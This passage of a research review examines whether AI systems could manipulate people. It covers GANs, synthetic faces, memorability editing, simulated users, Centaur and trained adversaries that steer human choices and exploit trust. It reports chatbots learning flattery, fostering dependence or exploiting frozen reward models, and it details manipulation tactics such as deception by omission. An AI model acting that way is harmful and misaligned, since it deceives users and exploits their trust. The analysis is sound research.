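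The argument also applies to chatbots because their rewards depend on people's reactions too. Krueger and colleagues noted that a system trained on human feedback could improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. A chatbot might do this by making users more dependent on it, or more confident in opinions that it can then agree with.

Mercier's mechanisms offer less protection against flattery and agreement, because they are good at catching claims that conflict with what someone already believes. The resistance view and the incentive view can therefore both be right. If people are hard to convert, a system rewarded for approval will do better by agreeing with them. Simon and Altay expect AI companions to match their users' opinions for much the same reason. They accept that this could be a problem, but note that friends and family already do it.

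### Where the three views part

The advantage view depends most on how accurately a system can model people. Simon and Altay doubt that the data are good enough, because personal data are often incomplete or out of date, and unexpected events change how people behave. The 2022 simulations give some reason to think that a rough model could be enough. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 histories of simulated users' choices, then used that model to train a recommender. When they tested the recommender on the simulated users, it still pulled them away from their original preferences. Its engagement score was 6.40, compared with 7.49 for a recommender trained directly on those users. But the researchers had given the model the correct rule for how users choose between items, and no company has such a rule for real people. The incentive view requires less accuracy, because a system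 can learn by trial and error what earns approval.

It is also unclear how much personal knowledge helps with persuasion. Rosenberg expects a stored record of someone's insecurities to be a powerful tool, while Simon and Altay cite experiments in which tailored political messages did no better than generic ones. These positions may be compatible, because personal knowledge could help a persuader choose whom to target even if it doesn't improve the message. Working America gained votes by choosing its audience well, and a chatbot could similarly use personal knowledge to recognise which users are likely to give in.

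On the incentive view, ordinary training will sometimes lead to manipulation that no one intended. A sceptic can reply that developers mostly reward single answers, that honest help also earns approval, and that a system may never discover manipulative strategies. Theory can't settle this, but researchers have since trained chatbots on user feedback to see what the chatbots learn.

The views also disagree about whether effects from experiments persist in ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were superhuman at persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably doesn't yet beat professionals outside experiments, but warns that its persuasive abilities are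 much harder to assess than its skill at mathematics or hacking. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, finds that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but it remains uncertain whether those campaigns change public opinion. The lack of visible effects counts against the more dramatic versions of the advantage view, but less against the incentive view, because a chatbot that slowly made people more certain or more dependent wouldn't swing an election, and few people outside the company would be able to notice.

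Finally, people and institutions may adapt. Simon and Altay point out that societies learned to live with staged photographs and Photoshop, and that people become more sceptical of advertisements as they see more of them. It is harder for people to adapt to a chatbot if they can't tell when it is influencing them. Companies could adapt too, and researchers are working on ways to make chatbots less sycophantic. Simon and Altay leave open whether this work will overcome the commercial pressure to build companions that keep people talking.

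## What generative adversarial networks add

Some predictions about AI manipulation refer to generative adversarial networks (GANs). In *Artificial Intelligence and the Manufacturing of Reality*, Paul and Posard imagine chatbots that experiment on the public to find out what provokes the strongest reactions. The chatbots would feed people's responses into a "generative adversarial network-like system", in which the public takes the place of one of the two networks, and so learn to manipulate people better.

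GANs can generate faces that people mistake for real ones. Researchers have also used them to make pictures more memorable and to simulate a platform's users. But a GAN on its own doesn't learn how to influence people.

### How a GAN learns

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has two networks that train against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a sample, such as a picture of a face. The discriminator, D, takes a sample, x, and estimates the probability that it came from the real data rather than from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

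One expression describes the whole contest:

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average. The first average, over real samples, is highest when the discriminator gives them probabilities close to 1. The second, over generated samples, is highest when the discriminator gives them probabilities close to 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the sum of the two averages and the generator to lower it.

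The training program alternates between the two networks. It takes a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator slightly so that it tells them apart better. It then generates a new batch and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator gives its samples a higher probability of being real. To do this, the program calculates how small changes to a sample would alter the discriminator's output, and works backwards to find the changes to the generator that would raise that probability.

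Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out the best possible discriminator for any given generator:

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

Here p_data(x) is how often x occurs in the real data and p_G(x) is how often the generator produces it. Suppose one type of face makes up 0.3 of the real data but only 0.1 of the generator's output. In an equal mix of real and generated faces, three out of four faces of that type are real, so the best estimate of the probability that one is real is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. This high estimate pushes the generator to make more of them. Once they make up 0.3 of its output too, the best estimate falls to 0.5.

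Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the contest has only one ideal outcome, in which the generator produces everything exactly as often as it occurs in the real data and the discriminator always outputs 0.5. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and real GANs fall short of this outcome. For example, a generator that trains too long without an update to the discriminator may turn many different random inputs into the same picture.

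### Why a GAN is not a persuader

A GAN learns to match its data, so its training does not favour samples that influence people. If a lender trained one on its old advertisements, an ideal generator would produce effective and ineffective advertisements in the same proportions as the originals. The expression above does not depend on whether anyone takes out a loan. To get more persuasive advertisements, the lender would have to add a measure of how people respond.

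Today's chatbots aren't GANs either, because neither pre-training nor reinforcement learning needs a discriminator to tell the chatbot's writing from a person's.

Paul and Posard's scenario also only partly resembles a GAN. The public would react to messages rather than judge whether they were real, and nobody would retrain the public after each round to be harder to fool. A GAN can calculate how each small change to its output would alter the discriminator's response, but the system couldn't do this with a person. It would have to try messages and keep the ones that worked, or train using a model that predicts people's reactions. Both are possible, so the risk is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't depend on GANs.

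A model that predicts people's reactions could serve as a reward model. Like a discriminator, a reward model scores another system's output, and training adjusts that system to raise the score. A discriminator estimates whether a sample is real, whereas a reward model predicts whether people would approve of it.

A discriminator keeps learning alongside the generator, so an error the generator exploits now may soon disappear. But developers usually leave a reward model unchanged while a chatbot trains on it, which gives the chatbot time to find and exploit the reward model's mistakes. Once a generator matches the data and the discriminator answers 0.5 to everything, the generator can't improve its score any further. A reward model has no similar stopping point. If annotators slightly preferred flattering answers, a chatbot could keep raising its score by becoming more flattering than anything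 the annotators saw.

### Synthetic faces

Even a system that only copies its data can help someone deceive people. Before the 2020 US election, a 17-year-old student invented a candidate for Congress and gave him a GAN-generated face from a public website. Twitter verified the candidate's account. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) studied how well such faces convince ordinary people.

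Researchers matched 400 faces generated by a GAN called StyleGAN2 with 400 photographs of real people of similar age, race, gender and appearance. They showed faces one at a time to 315 people, who correctly said whether a face was real or synthetic 48.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. A new group of 219 people learned about common flaws in synthetic faces and received feedback after each answer, but got only 59% right.

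Another 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked on a scale from 1 to 7. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers* reports that the average rating was 7.7% higher for synthetic faces. If the real faces had averaged 4, the synthetic ones would have averaged about 4.3. Smiling doesn't explain the difference, since 65.5% of the real faces were smiling, compared with 58.8% of the synthetic ones. The researchers suggest that synthetic faces look more like the average face, which people tend to trust.

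Nobody had trained StyleGAN2 to produce trustworthy faces, and a generator that matched its data perfectly would produce faces with the same average trust rating as the real ones. If people trust the synthetic faces more because they look more average, the generator probably copied its data imperfectly, producing too many typical faces and too few unusual ones.

The difference in trust may not hold for other faces or other questions. *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust* compared people's trust ratings for five sets of faces, one of which was made by AI. The ratings were roughly equal, except for a set of "low trust" faces, which people trusted less. Ratings also don't show whether a synthetic face would make anyone more likely to believe a claim or sign a loan agreement.

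GAN faces have since become harder to detect. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed people a real face beside one from StyleGAN3, a newer version. Typical viewers picked out the synthetic face only 42% of the time, so they more often mistook it for the real one. Super-recognisers, people exceptionally good at recognising faces, managed 54%. After about five minutes of training to spot flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, separate groups of typical viewers and super-recognisers scored 48% and 64% respectively. This training may become less useful as generators make fewer visible mistakes.

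Many popular image generators now use diffusion models instead of GANs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps, without needing a discriminator. Users can describe the person they want to see, whereas GANs such as StyleGAN2 usually offer little control over how the person looks.

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, used ChatGPT and a diffusion model to make a fictional counterpart for each of 96 real photographs. Viewers did worse than guessing at telling real from synthetic, and by the researchers' estimate recognised only about 20% of the synthetic faces. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested faces from Adobe Firefly, another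 diffusion model, and their viewers did much better.

| Study | Source of the synthetic faces | Viewers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 (GAN) | 315 | 48% |
| Gray and colleagues, typical viewers | StyleGAN3 (GAN) | 119 | 42% |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT (diffusion) | 110 | 43% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly (diffusion) | 172 | 65% |

The switch to diffusion can't explain these differences, because the best and nearly the worst results both involve diffusion models. How the participants and images were prepared probably matters. Ivory and colleagues' participants studied labelled examples and practised with feedback before the test, and those who relied more on skin smoothness were more accurate. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of their synthetic images to match the real photographs, which may have removed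 useful clues.

People may also find other kinds of pictures easier to judge than portraits. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes a study of 50,444 people who recognised 76% of synthetic images from several popular generators. The images included full-length figures and groups. But in all these studies, viewers knew that some of the images were fake. Someone looking at a profile picture usually has no such warning. A fraudster can also generate hundreds of faces and use the most convincing one.

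### Making pictures more memorable

A GAN can do more than copy if researchers combine it with a model of how people respond. *GANalyze* (Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues, 2019) did this for memorability. It combined BigGAN, a GAN already trained to make pictures of animals, food and everyday objects, with MemNet, a network that predicts how memorable a picture is.

BigGAN makes each picture from a list of random numbers, z, and small changes to the list change the picture gradually. The researchers looked for a direction, θ, in which to move these numbers so that the picture became more memorable. The new list is

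z + αθ

where α sets how far to move. Training adjusted θ until moving by α changed MemNet's score by as close to α as possible, on average, across 400,000 random starting points. A positive α should make a picture more memorable, and a negative α less.

In the altered pictures, the main object tended to become larger, rounder and closer to the centre, against a simpler background. Colours became brighter, and some dogs got more expressive eyes. The researchers had not specified any of these changes.

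The researchers then tested the pictures on people recruited online. Participants watched a stream of images, each shown for 0.6 seconds, and pressed a key whenever an image repeated. Test pictures repeated after 34 to 139 other images. No participant saw more than one version of the same picture. The researchers collected about 4,740 responses for each of five settings of α, from −0.2 to 0.2.

People recognised more pictures with each increase in α. The odds of recognising a picture were about 2.2 times as high at the highest setting as at the lowest. If people recognised 70% of the least memorable versions, they would recognise about 83% of the most memorable ones. In a separate test, the changes didn't make it easier to tell the pictures from real photographs. Enlarging the object by itself also made pictures more likely to be recognised, but it raised the odds by only about a fifth over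 the whole range, so size explains only part of the effect.

This is good evidence that a system can use a model of people to change how they respond, without anyone telling it what to change. But the adversarial training only supplied realistic pictures. MemNet guided the changes, and a different kind of image generator could replace BigGAN. *CogBlender* (2026) applies a similar idea to images generated from text, with controls for memorability and for how pleasant, intense or controllable the emotion in an image feels.

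Goetschalckx and colleagues also trained versions to make pictures more beautiful or more emotionally positive. The predicted scores rose, but the researchers didn't report whether the more emotionally positive pictures made people feel better. People can also remember an advertisement without agreeing with it. To make pictures that persuaded people to borrow, a lender would need a network that could accurately predict borrowing, which is much harder to measure than memory. The method worked only on pictures that BigGAN had generated, and BigGAN couldn't make realistic people. Goetschalckx and colleagues warned that misuse would be a particular concern with faces.

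### Learning to imitate a platform's users

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*, used the idea behind GANs to imitate people's choices. They wanted to train a recommender system without testing it on real users, who might leave if it showed them too many bad recommendations. They first built a learner model, a model fitted to human choices that stands in for a person while another system is trained.

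The simulated user sees a page of items and clicks on one or none. A reward function, r, estimates how much the user would like each item, given what they clicked on before. For instance, someone might come to enjoy a singer after hearing one song and later get bored of her. The simulated user is the generator, which produces clicks, and the reward function is the discriminator. Training adjusts the reward function to score real clicks above simulated ones and adjusts the simulated user to choose items with higher scores, which makes the simulated clicks more like the real ones.

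In the main version of the model, the probability that the user picks item i from a page of k items is

e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + … + e^(r_k))

With only two items, this formula is the same as the one many developers use for reward models. Chen and colleagues proved that this version of the contest gives the same result as choosing the rewards that make the recorded clicks most probable. A discriminator therefore most closely resembles a reward model here, but a company could fit the same model to its logs without the adversarial contest.

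The researchers tested the model on six sets of real records, including film ratings, music listening and a month of clicks by 50,000 news readers. It predicted users' next choices better than all the competing methods on four of the six, but on three of those four its lead was less than one percentage point. On a set of shopping records, its best version scored 52.9%, while another method reached 61.3%.

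The researchers then trained recommenders on simulated news readers, using data from 2,500 users. With five articles on a page, a recommender that always showed the articles most likely to get an immediate click had a click rate of 71%. One that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead reached 77%. Practising on simulated users also saved a lot of time, because a recommender without this practice needed about 100,000 interactions with new users to do as well as one that had practised.

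To practise persuasion, a program would need a realistic imitation of a person. A company can build a rough imitation from its logs and let a recommender practise on it as often as it likes. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (2019) adds a separate discriminator that compares simulated sequences of recommendations and clicks with real ones, which goes some way towards making the imitation realistic.

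But Chen and colleagues never tested their recommender on real people. The "new users" were a second simulation, fitted to 1,000 different users, so the results could look better than they should if both simulations made the same mistakes. The researchers also treated the reward as the user's satisfaction, although they had inferred it from clicks, so a reader who clicks on angry stories and regrets it later would look satisfied. They mention that a company could add its own benefit to the reward. A recommender would then have an incentive to find choices that suited the company better than the user. Researchers have since trained adversaries against models of human choice for this kind of steering.

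### Adversarial examples and human vision

People sometimes confuse GANs with adversarial examples, partly because of the name. Ian Goodfellow, who led the original work on GANs, has also studied adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer, such as a photograph of a panda altered slightly so that a network labels it a gibbon. The attacker doesn't have to train anything. They take a trained network, calculate which small changes to the pixels would make the wrong answer more likely, and limit how much any pixel can change.

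Such changes often fool networks other than the one the attacker used, so they might also fool people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed images to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' input to imitate the human eye. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each.

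In one test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see a picture of an aeroplane that the researchers had altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted answer, "dog" in this example, more than half the time. People also made more mistakes when the researchers added the pattern of changes the right way up than when they added it upside down, so the cause wasn't simply a loss of image quality.

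Adversarial effects on people depend on how researchers test for them. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and the answers on offer. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later found a small effect even when people had unlimited time. The researchers showed people two slightly different versions of the same picture, for example of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat.

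In one experiment, people chose the version the researchers expected 52% of the time when the changes were smallest, at most 2 levels on a 256-level scale. A neural network that the researchers hadn't used to design the images chose that version 85.3% of the time. When people only had to say what was in a single picture, they made few mistakes even with larger changes.

Veerabadran and colleagues point out that even an effect this small could add up across a large population. They leave open whether changes like the ones that make an image look slightly more like a cat could also make a politician look more trustworthy.

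## From predicting choices to steering them

A system that practises on a model of a person will learn the wrong lessons if the model is poor. It can still learn the wrong lessons from a model that predicts the person's choices well, because those predictions may only hold in circumstances like those in the model's data. To help steer someone, the model has to forecast how their behaviour would change if the circumstances were altered, perhaps in a way nobody has tried before.

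### Forecasting individual choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. Many of the experiments are simple games, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines, while others test memory or learning. They rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, every choice and its result.

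They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on these transcripts. They kept the model's original parameters fixed and trained only a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of its size. Training used the same error as pre-training, −log p, but counted it only where the text recorded a participant's choice. Centaur therefore learned to predict what participants did rather than how experimenters word their instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor.

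The researchers tested Centaur on the choices of the 10% of participants they had kept out of its training data. Its average error was 0.44, which corresponds to giving a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models that psychologists use for particular tasks. The researchers also tried it on experiments unlike those in its training data. One replaced the spaceships in the original story with magic carpets, and another added a third option to a game that Centaur had seen only with two. The table converts the average errors into probabilities.

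| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar game, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar game, third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 19% | 15% | none available |

The specialised model did little better than guessing once the game had a third option, while Centaur did as well as before. That flexibility would be valuable to a company because its products keep changing. But Centaur had no information about participants' age, personality or income, and most of the data came from Western, educated populations.

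### Predicting the next choice without explaining it

Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and they swap after 50 rounds. People usually stick with the machine that has been paying, and switch several rounds after the swap. A model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice would be right on most rounds, but if it played the game by itself, it would never switch.

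Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used this game to test Centaur and found a similar weakness. When Centaur was given a player's actual choices up to that point, it predicted the next one better than ordinary Llama did. When it had only its own earlier choices to go on, it reacted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The players were themselves simulated, using a standard formula for learning, but Centaur also had trouble in tests with human data. On a card-sorting task outside its training data, it made many more errors than people do.

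The two teams disagree about how well Centaur simulates people in a game where players have either one or six free choices left. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they find out. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, scored about as well as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues tracked how often it picked the better option as the game went on, and found that it didn't reproduce the human pattern. A simulation can evidently match people on some measures and miss the effect that the experiment was about.

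Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs task instructions to predict people's choices. For the four tasks it predicts best, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. When they left only the sequence of past choices, it still beat those models on two. It did better with the full text, so it makes some use of the instructions. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies heavily on superficial patterns, which could include people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls this approach a move towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition".

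A model that has learned people's habits may not show what would break those habits. This may not matter to a company that only wants to predict someone's next click, but it matters much more to one that wants to change it.

### Forecasting the effect of a message

Other researchers have asked language models to forecast changes in behaviour directly. They have a model answer as if it were many different people, some of whom have read a message and some of whom haven't. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the predicted effect of the message. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects on 105,165 Americans. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-4 did at least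 as well as human forecasters.

A high correlation means that the model ranked the effects in roughly the right order, but their sizes could still be wrong, since doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. Survey experiments also mostly measure what people say, so they may not show a lender which loan agreements people would sign.

Forecasts of behaviour look much worse. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used data on 59,508 people in 62 countries from an experiment with 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change. Three language models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action. On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers differed from the real ones by 24 to 26 points on average. Simple statistical models fitted to human data were hardly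 better, at 23 to 24 points. But the language models' estimates of how much each intervention changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the simple models.

When Li and Ji gave the language models examples of answers from similar people, the simulated answers came closer to the real ones, but the predicted effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases. For environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8 points to 44. One reason may be that the simulated people's actions matched their beliefs too closely. The correlation between belief and action was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations, but only 0.11 among the real participants. When Li and Ji rewrote some of the messages to argue the opposite, the predicted effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but those on action showed no consistent pattern.

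All three models were small, and newer ones may do better. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, used GPT-4o, a larger model, to simulate foreign-policy experiments in which people decided alone or in groups. In one, participants chose how to respond to an epidemic after reading about either lives saved or lives lost. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human effects in all three experiments on individuals and in five of six comparisons involving groups, though the simulated effect sizes could be wrong. The human results came out in 2022, so GPT-4o's training data may include them. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

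A persuader could also use a model that predicts people's choices to decide which messages to test. A lender, for example, might have the model rank a hundred sales pitches and then try the top five on customers. This would save a lot of testing, but only the customers' responses would show whether any of the pitches worked.

### Training an adversary on a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) went further and trained software, which they call an adversary, to steer people towards a target behaviour. Reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than they could make with human players, so they trained the adversary on a learner model instead.

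They began by recording people doing a task under ordinary conditions and fitting a recurrent neural network to their choices. This kind of network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. On turn t, it updates the summary, x, with

x_t = f(x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_t)

where a_{t−1} is the person's last action, r_{t−1} is the reward it earned, and o_t is what the person sees now. The network then turns x_t into a probability for each possible next action. As with Centaur, training reduced the average of −log p for the actions people actually took. These networks were tiny, with no more than ten units holding the summary. Dezfouli and colleagues kept them small partly so that they would behave sensibly in situations missing from the data.

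Next, the researchers froze the learner model and trained the adversary against it. On each turn, the adversary typically received the summary, x_t, and chose which actions to reward or what to show next. It earned points when the learner model did what the researchers wanted. Training maximised the adversary's total points over the whole task rather than its points on each turn. The researchers also limited what the adversary could do, because it would be unsurprising if people preferred an option that always gave a reward.

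Finally, they tested the adversary on new people. Each person now made the choices in place of the learner model, which updated its summary after each one. The adversary used that summary to select its next move. The researchers did not train either network further during the game. Most of what the system had learned about people therefore came from others beforehand, although CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, described a machine that gained insights from participants' responses.

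### Steering a choice between equal options

In the first task, people chose 100 times between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they hadn't. The adversary had to make them prefer one square, the target, while placing exactly 25 rewards on each. Someone who always chose the same square would therefore win 25 cents, whichever square it was. The adversary placed the rewards before each choice, and people saw only the result for the square they picked.

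Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to the choices of 484 people and then tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time on average. They would be expected to choose it 50% of the time if they had no preference. The adversary did better against the learner model, at 76.4%.

The researchers ran simulated games to see how the adversary did this. In one, it began by repeatedly rewarding the target square. Once the simulated player had settled on that square, the adversary started placing rewards on the other one, where the player was unlikely to find them. It rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the player there and saved rewards for later. If the player tried the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

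In another game, the player tended to switch back and forth. After trying the other square and winning nothing, it usually returned to the target on the next turn. The adversary used that turn to place a reward on the other square.

A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose each square has 25 rewards, and someone chooses the target on 80% of the turns when it has a reward, but the other square on only 10% of the turns when that one has a reward. They will get 20 rewards from the target and, on average, 2.5 from the other square. If they choose the target 70 times in total, 29% of those choices will be rewarded, compared with 8% of their choices of the other square.

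It is then reasonable for the person to prefer the target, given everything they have seen. The adversary exploits the fact that people learn only about the options they try and stop trying options that seem bad, so it doesn't need them to be careless or greedy. It deceives by omission. Every smiley face is genuine, but the person ends up with a false belief because the adversary controls which facts they come across.

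The adversary's tactics also depended on how its target learned. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against a simple learning formula called Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value, V, for each option. After each choice, it updates the value of the chosen option with

V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is the reward and α sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.5 and V is 0.4, a reward of 1 raises V to 0.7, and no reward lowers it to 0.2. The second adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time. But when the researchers tried it on the learner model of humans, it managed only 58.1%, and the adversary for humans managed only 55.2% on simulated Q-learners. An adversary that has practised on the wrong kind of learner loses most of its power.

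### Provoking mistakes and exploiting trust

The second task tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common "go" shape, but not for the "no-go" shape, which appeared 10% of the time. The adversary could change the order of the shapes, but not the number of each. It received no information about how a particular person was responding.

The researchers trained the adversary using a learner model fitted to 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. Those people made 9.5 mistakes on average, while 139 new people facing the adversary made 11.7. The adversary put more of the no-go shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to slip up. It still spread them out, because a cluster would have made people more cautious.

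Two extra mistakes in 350 turns is a small effect, though the adversary had limited means of influencing people. The researchers collected the two groups' data at different stages, so some of the difference could come from differences between the participants. If the effect is real, it shows that a system can exploit a shared human weakness without observing the individual it targets.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units of money and decided how much to send to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. The learner model was trained on data from 232 people who had played with a trustee that made random repayments. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment.

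Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and tested it on 209 people. The adversary made large repayments at first, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. When investors were very cautious, it repaid up to 75% in the early rounds to encourage them to invest.

Repaying generously at first can earn the trustee more later. Suppose an investor starts a round with 20 units and sends 4. The trustee receives 12, returns 9 and keeps 3, so the investor finishes with 25. If this persuades the investor to send 16 next time, the trustee receives 48 and can keep 36 by returning only a quarter. The adversary earned significantly more this way than a trustee that made random repayments. Con artists have long used the same trick, but the adversary found it without being programmed to, by practising on a network that had learned from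 other people's games how repayments affect trust.

The researchers trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and tested it on 155 people. It also began by building trust, but then kept repaying. When an investor sent 10 units, the adversary returned around 30% of the tripled amount, leaving each player with about 20. The gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayments. The method can therefore also steer people towards an outcome many would welcome, although they still don't know they are being steered.

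### Mathematical models against intuition

Dezfouli and colleagues borrowed the two-square task from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. Choice architecture influences decisions using general psychological principles, such as the strength of first impressions. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether using quantitative models of choice, which they called choice engineering, would work better. They invited researchers to design reward schedules that would make people prefer one of two options, with 25 rewards on each as before. Entrants could submit a static schedule, fixed in advance, or a dynamic one that responded to each person's choices.

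There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules, too many to try them all even in simulation, but a designer with an accurate model of people can search for a good one. Dan and Loewenstein illustrated this with a simulated player that followed Q-learning. A simple schedule that put the target's rewards first and the other option's last got the player to choose the target 55% of the time. A static schedule optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64%, and a dynamic one raised it to 70%. Static and dynamic schedules optimised for a different model of choice reached only 53% and 52%, less than the simple schedule.

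In the competition, 3,521 people played against the submitted schedules. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concluded that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the winning schedule used a model called CATIE, which combines several human tendencies. Its simulated player considers what happened in similar situations, follows trends, sticks with its last choice and sometimes explores. Ori Plonsky helped design this schedule and became a co-author of the results paper, as the competition's rules allowed winners to do.

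That conclusion seems to apply only to static schedules. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a dynamic entry called RaCaS that beat every other entry, static or dynamic. In *Behind RaCaS*, Haran Shani-Narkiss writes that the idea came when he and Oren Amsalem, both doctoral students, were testing static schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. The two students wondered whether people would stay with an option just because they could see a pattern in it.

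RaCaS therefore rewarded the target in a regular sequence. At first every second click on it produced a reward, then every third, fourth and fifth, before the gaps became shorter again. If someone tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they came back to the target and stayed. RaCaS placed rewards on the other option only when the target was also about to give one, or near the end. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time.

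| What set the rewards | Who or what was choosing | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained on human data | 157 people | 70% |
| Adversary trained on human data | Learner model of humans | 76% |
| Adversary trained on Q-learning | Learner model of humans | 58% |
| RaCaS, a rule based on a hunch | 262 people | 70% |
| Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem's best static schedule | People in the competition | about 64% |

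Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem also based their static schedules on intuition, and the best of these was not significantly worse than the winning static schedule, which was based on CATIE. Hebrew University reports that the CATIE schedule did significantly better than the intuitive ones. Both could be true if the intuitive schedules varied a lot and the university compared the CATIE schedule with all of them as a group.

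On this task, an adversary that had learned from hundreds of people's choices did no better than a rule written by two students. This counts somewhat against the advantage view, though the groups of players were different, and the 25-reward limit may make it hard for any method to get far beyond 70%. The more important difference may be how much human thought each method needed. RaCaS works for one game, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues applied the same general procedure to three quite different tasks, and the training found a suitable tactic each time. A company with thousands of small decisions to optimise would probably care more about this flexibility than about a few extra percentage points.

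RaCaS also provides a rare measurement of how much steering harms people. Its players won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have won by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28, while the rest won 24.6. The harm was about three cents per player, but it came entirely from influence, since both options offered the same rewards.

### Who is easier to steer

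People varied widely around these averages. Some RaCaS players chose the target almost every time, while others hardly favoured it. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried to explain such differences using the two-option and go/no-go tasks. They fitted recurrent networks with only four units, few enough for researchers to see how each kind of event changes the network's preference.

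Dezfouli and colleagues looked at the network's fixed points. A fixed point is the value at which the network's preference would settle if the same event happened over and over. They express it in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when the probability p is 50%. In the two-option task, the fixed point for choosing a particular option and winning nothing moved from −0.24 (about 44%) under ordinary conditions to +1.11 (about 75%) under an adversary. The fixed points for winning a reward didn't change significantly. This fits the tactics the researchers saw, because an adversary that hides rewards mainly controls when people win nothing.

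George and colleagues report that people's fixed points at baseline predicted their susceptibility (r = −0.60), which would account for about a third of the variation between people. The 36% who resisted were close to indifferent at the start. The researchers propose that auditors could fit the same kind of network to a platform's records and look for users whose fixed points have drifted outside the normal range.

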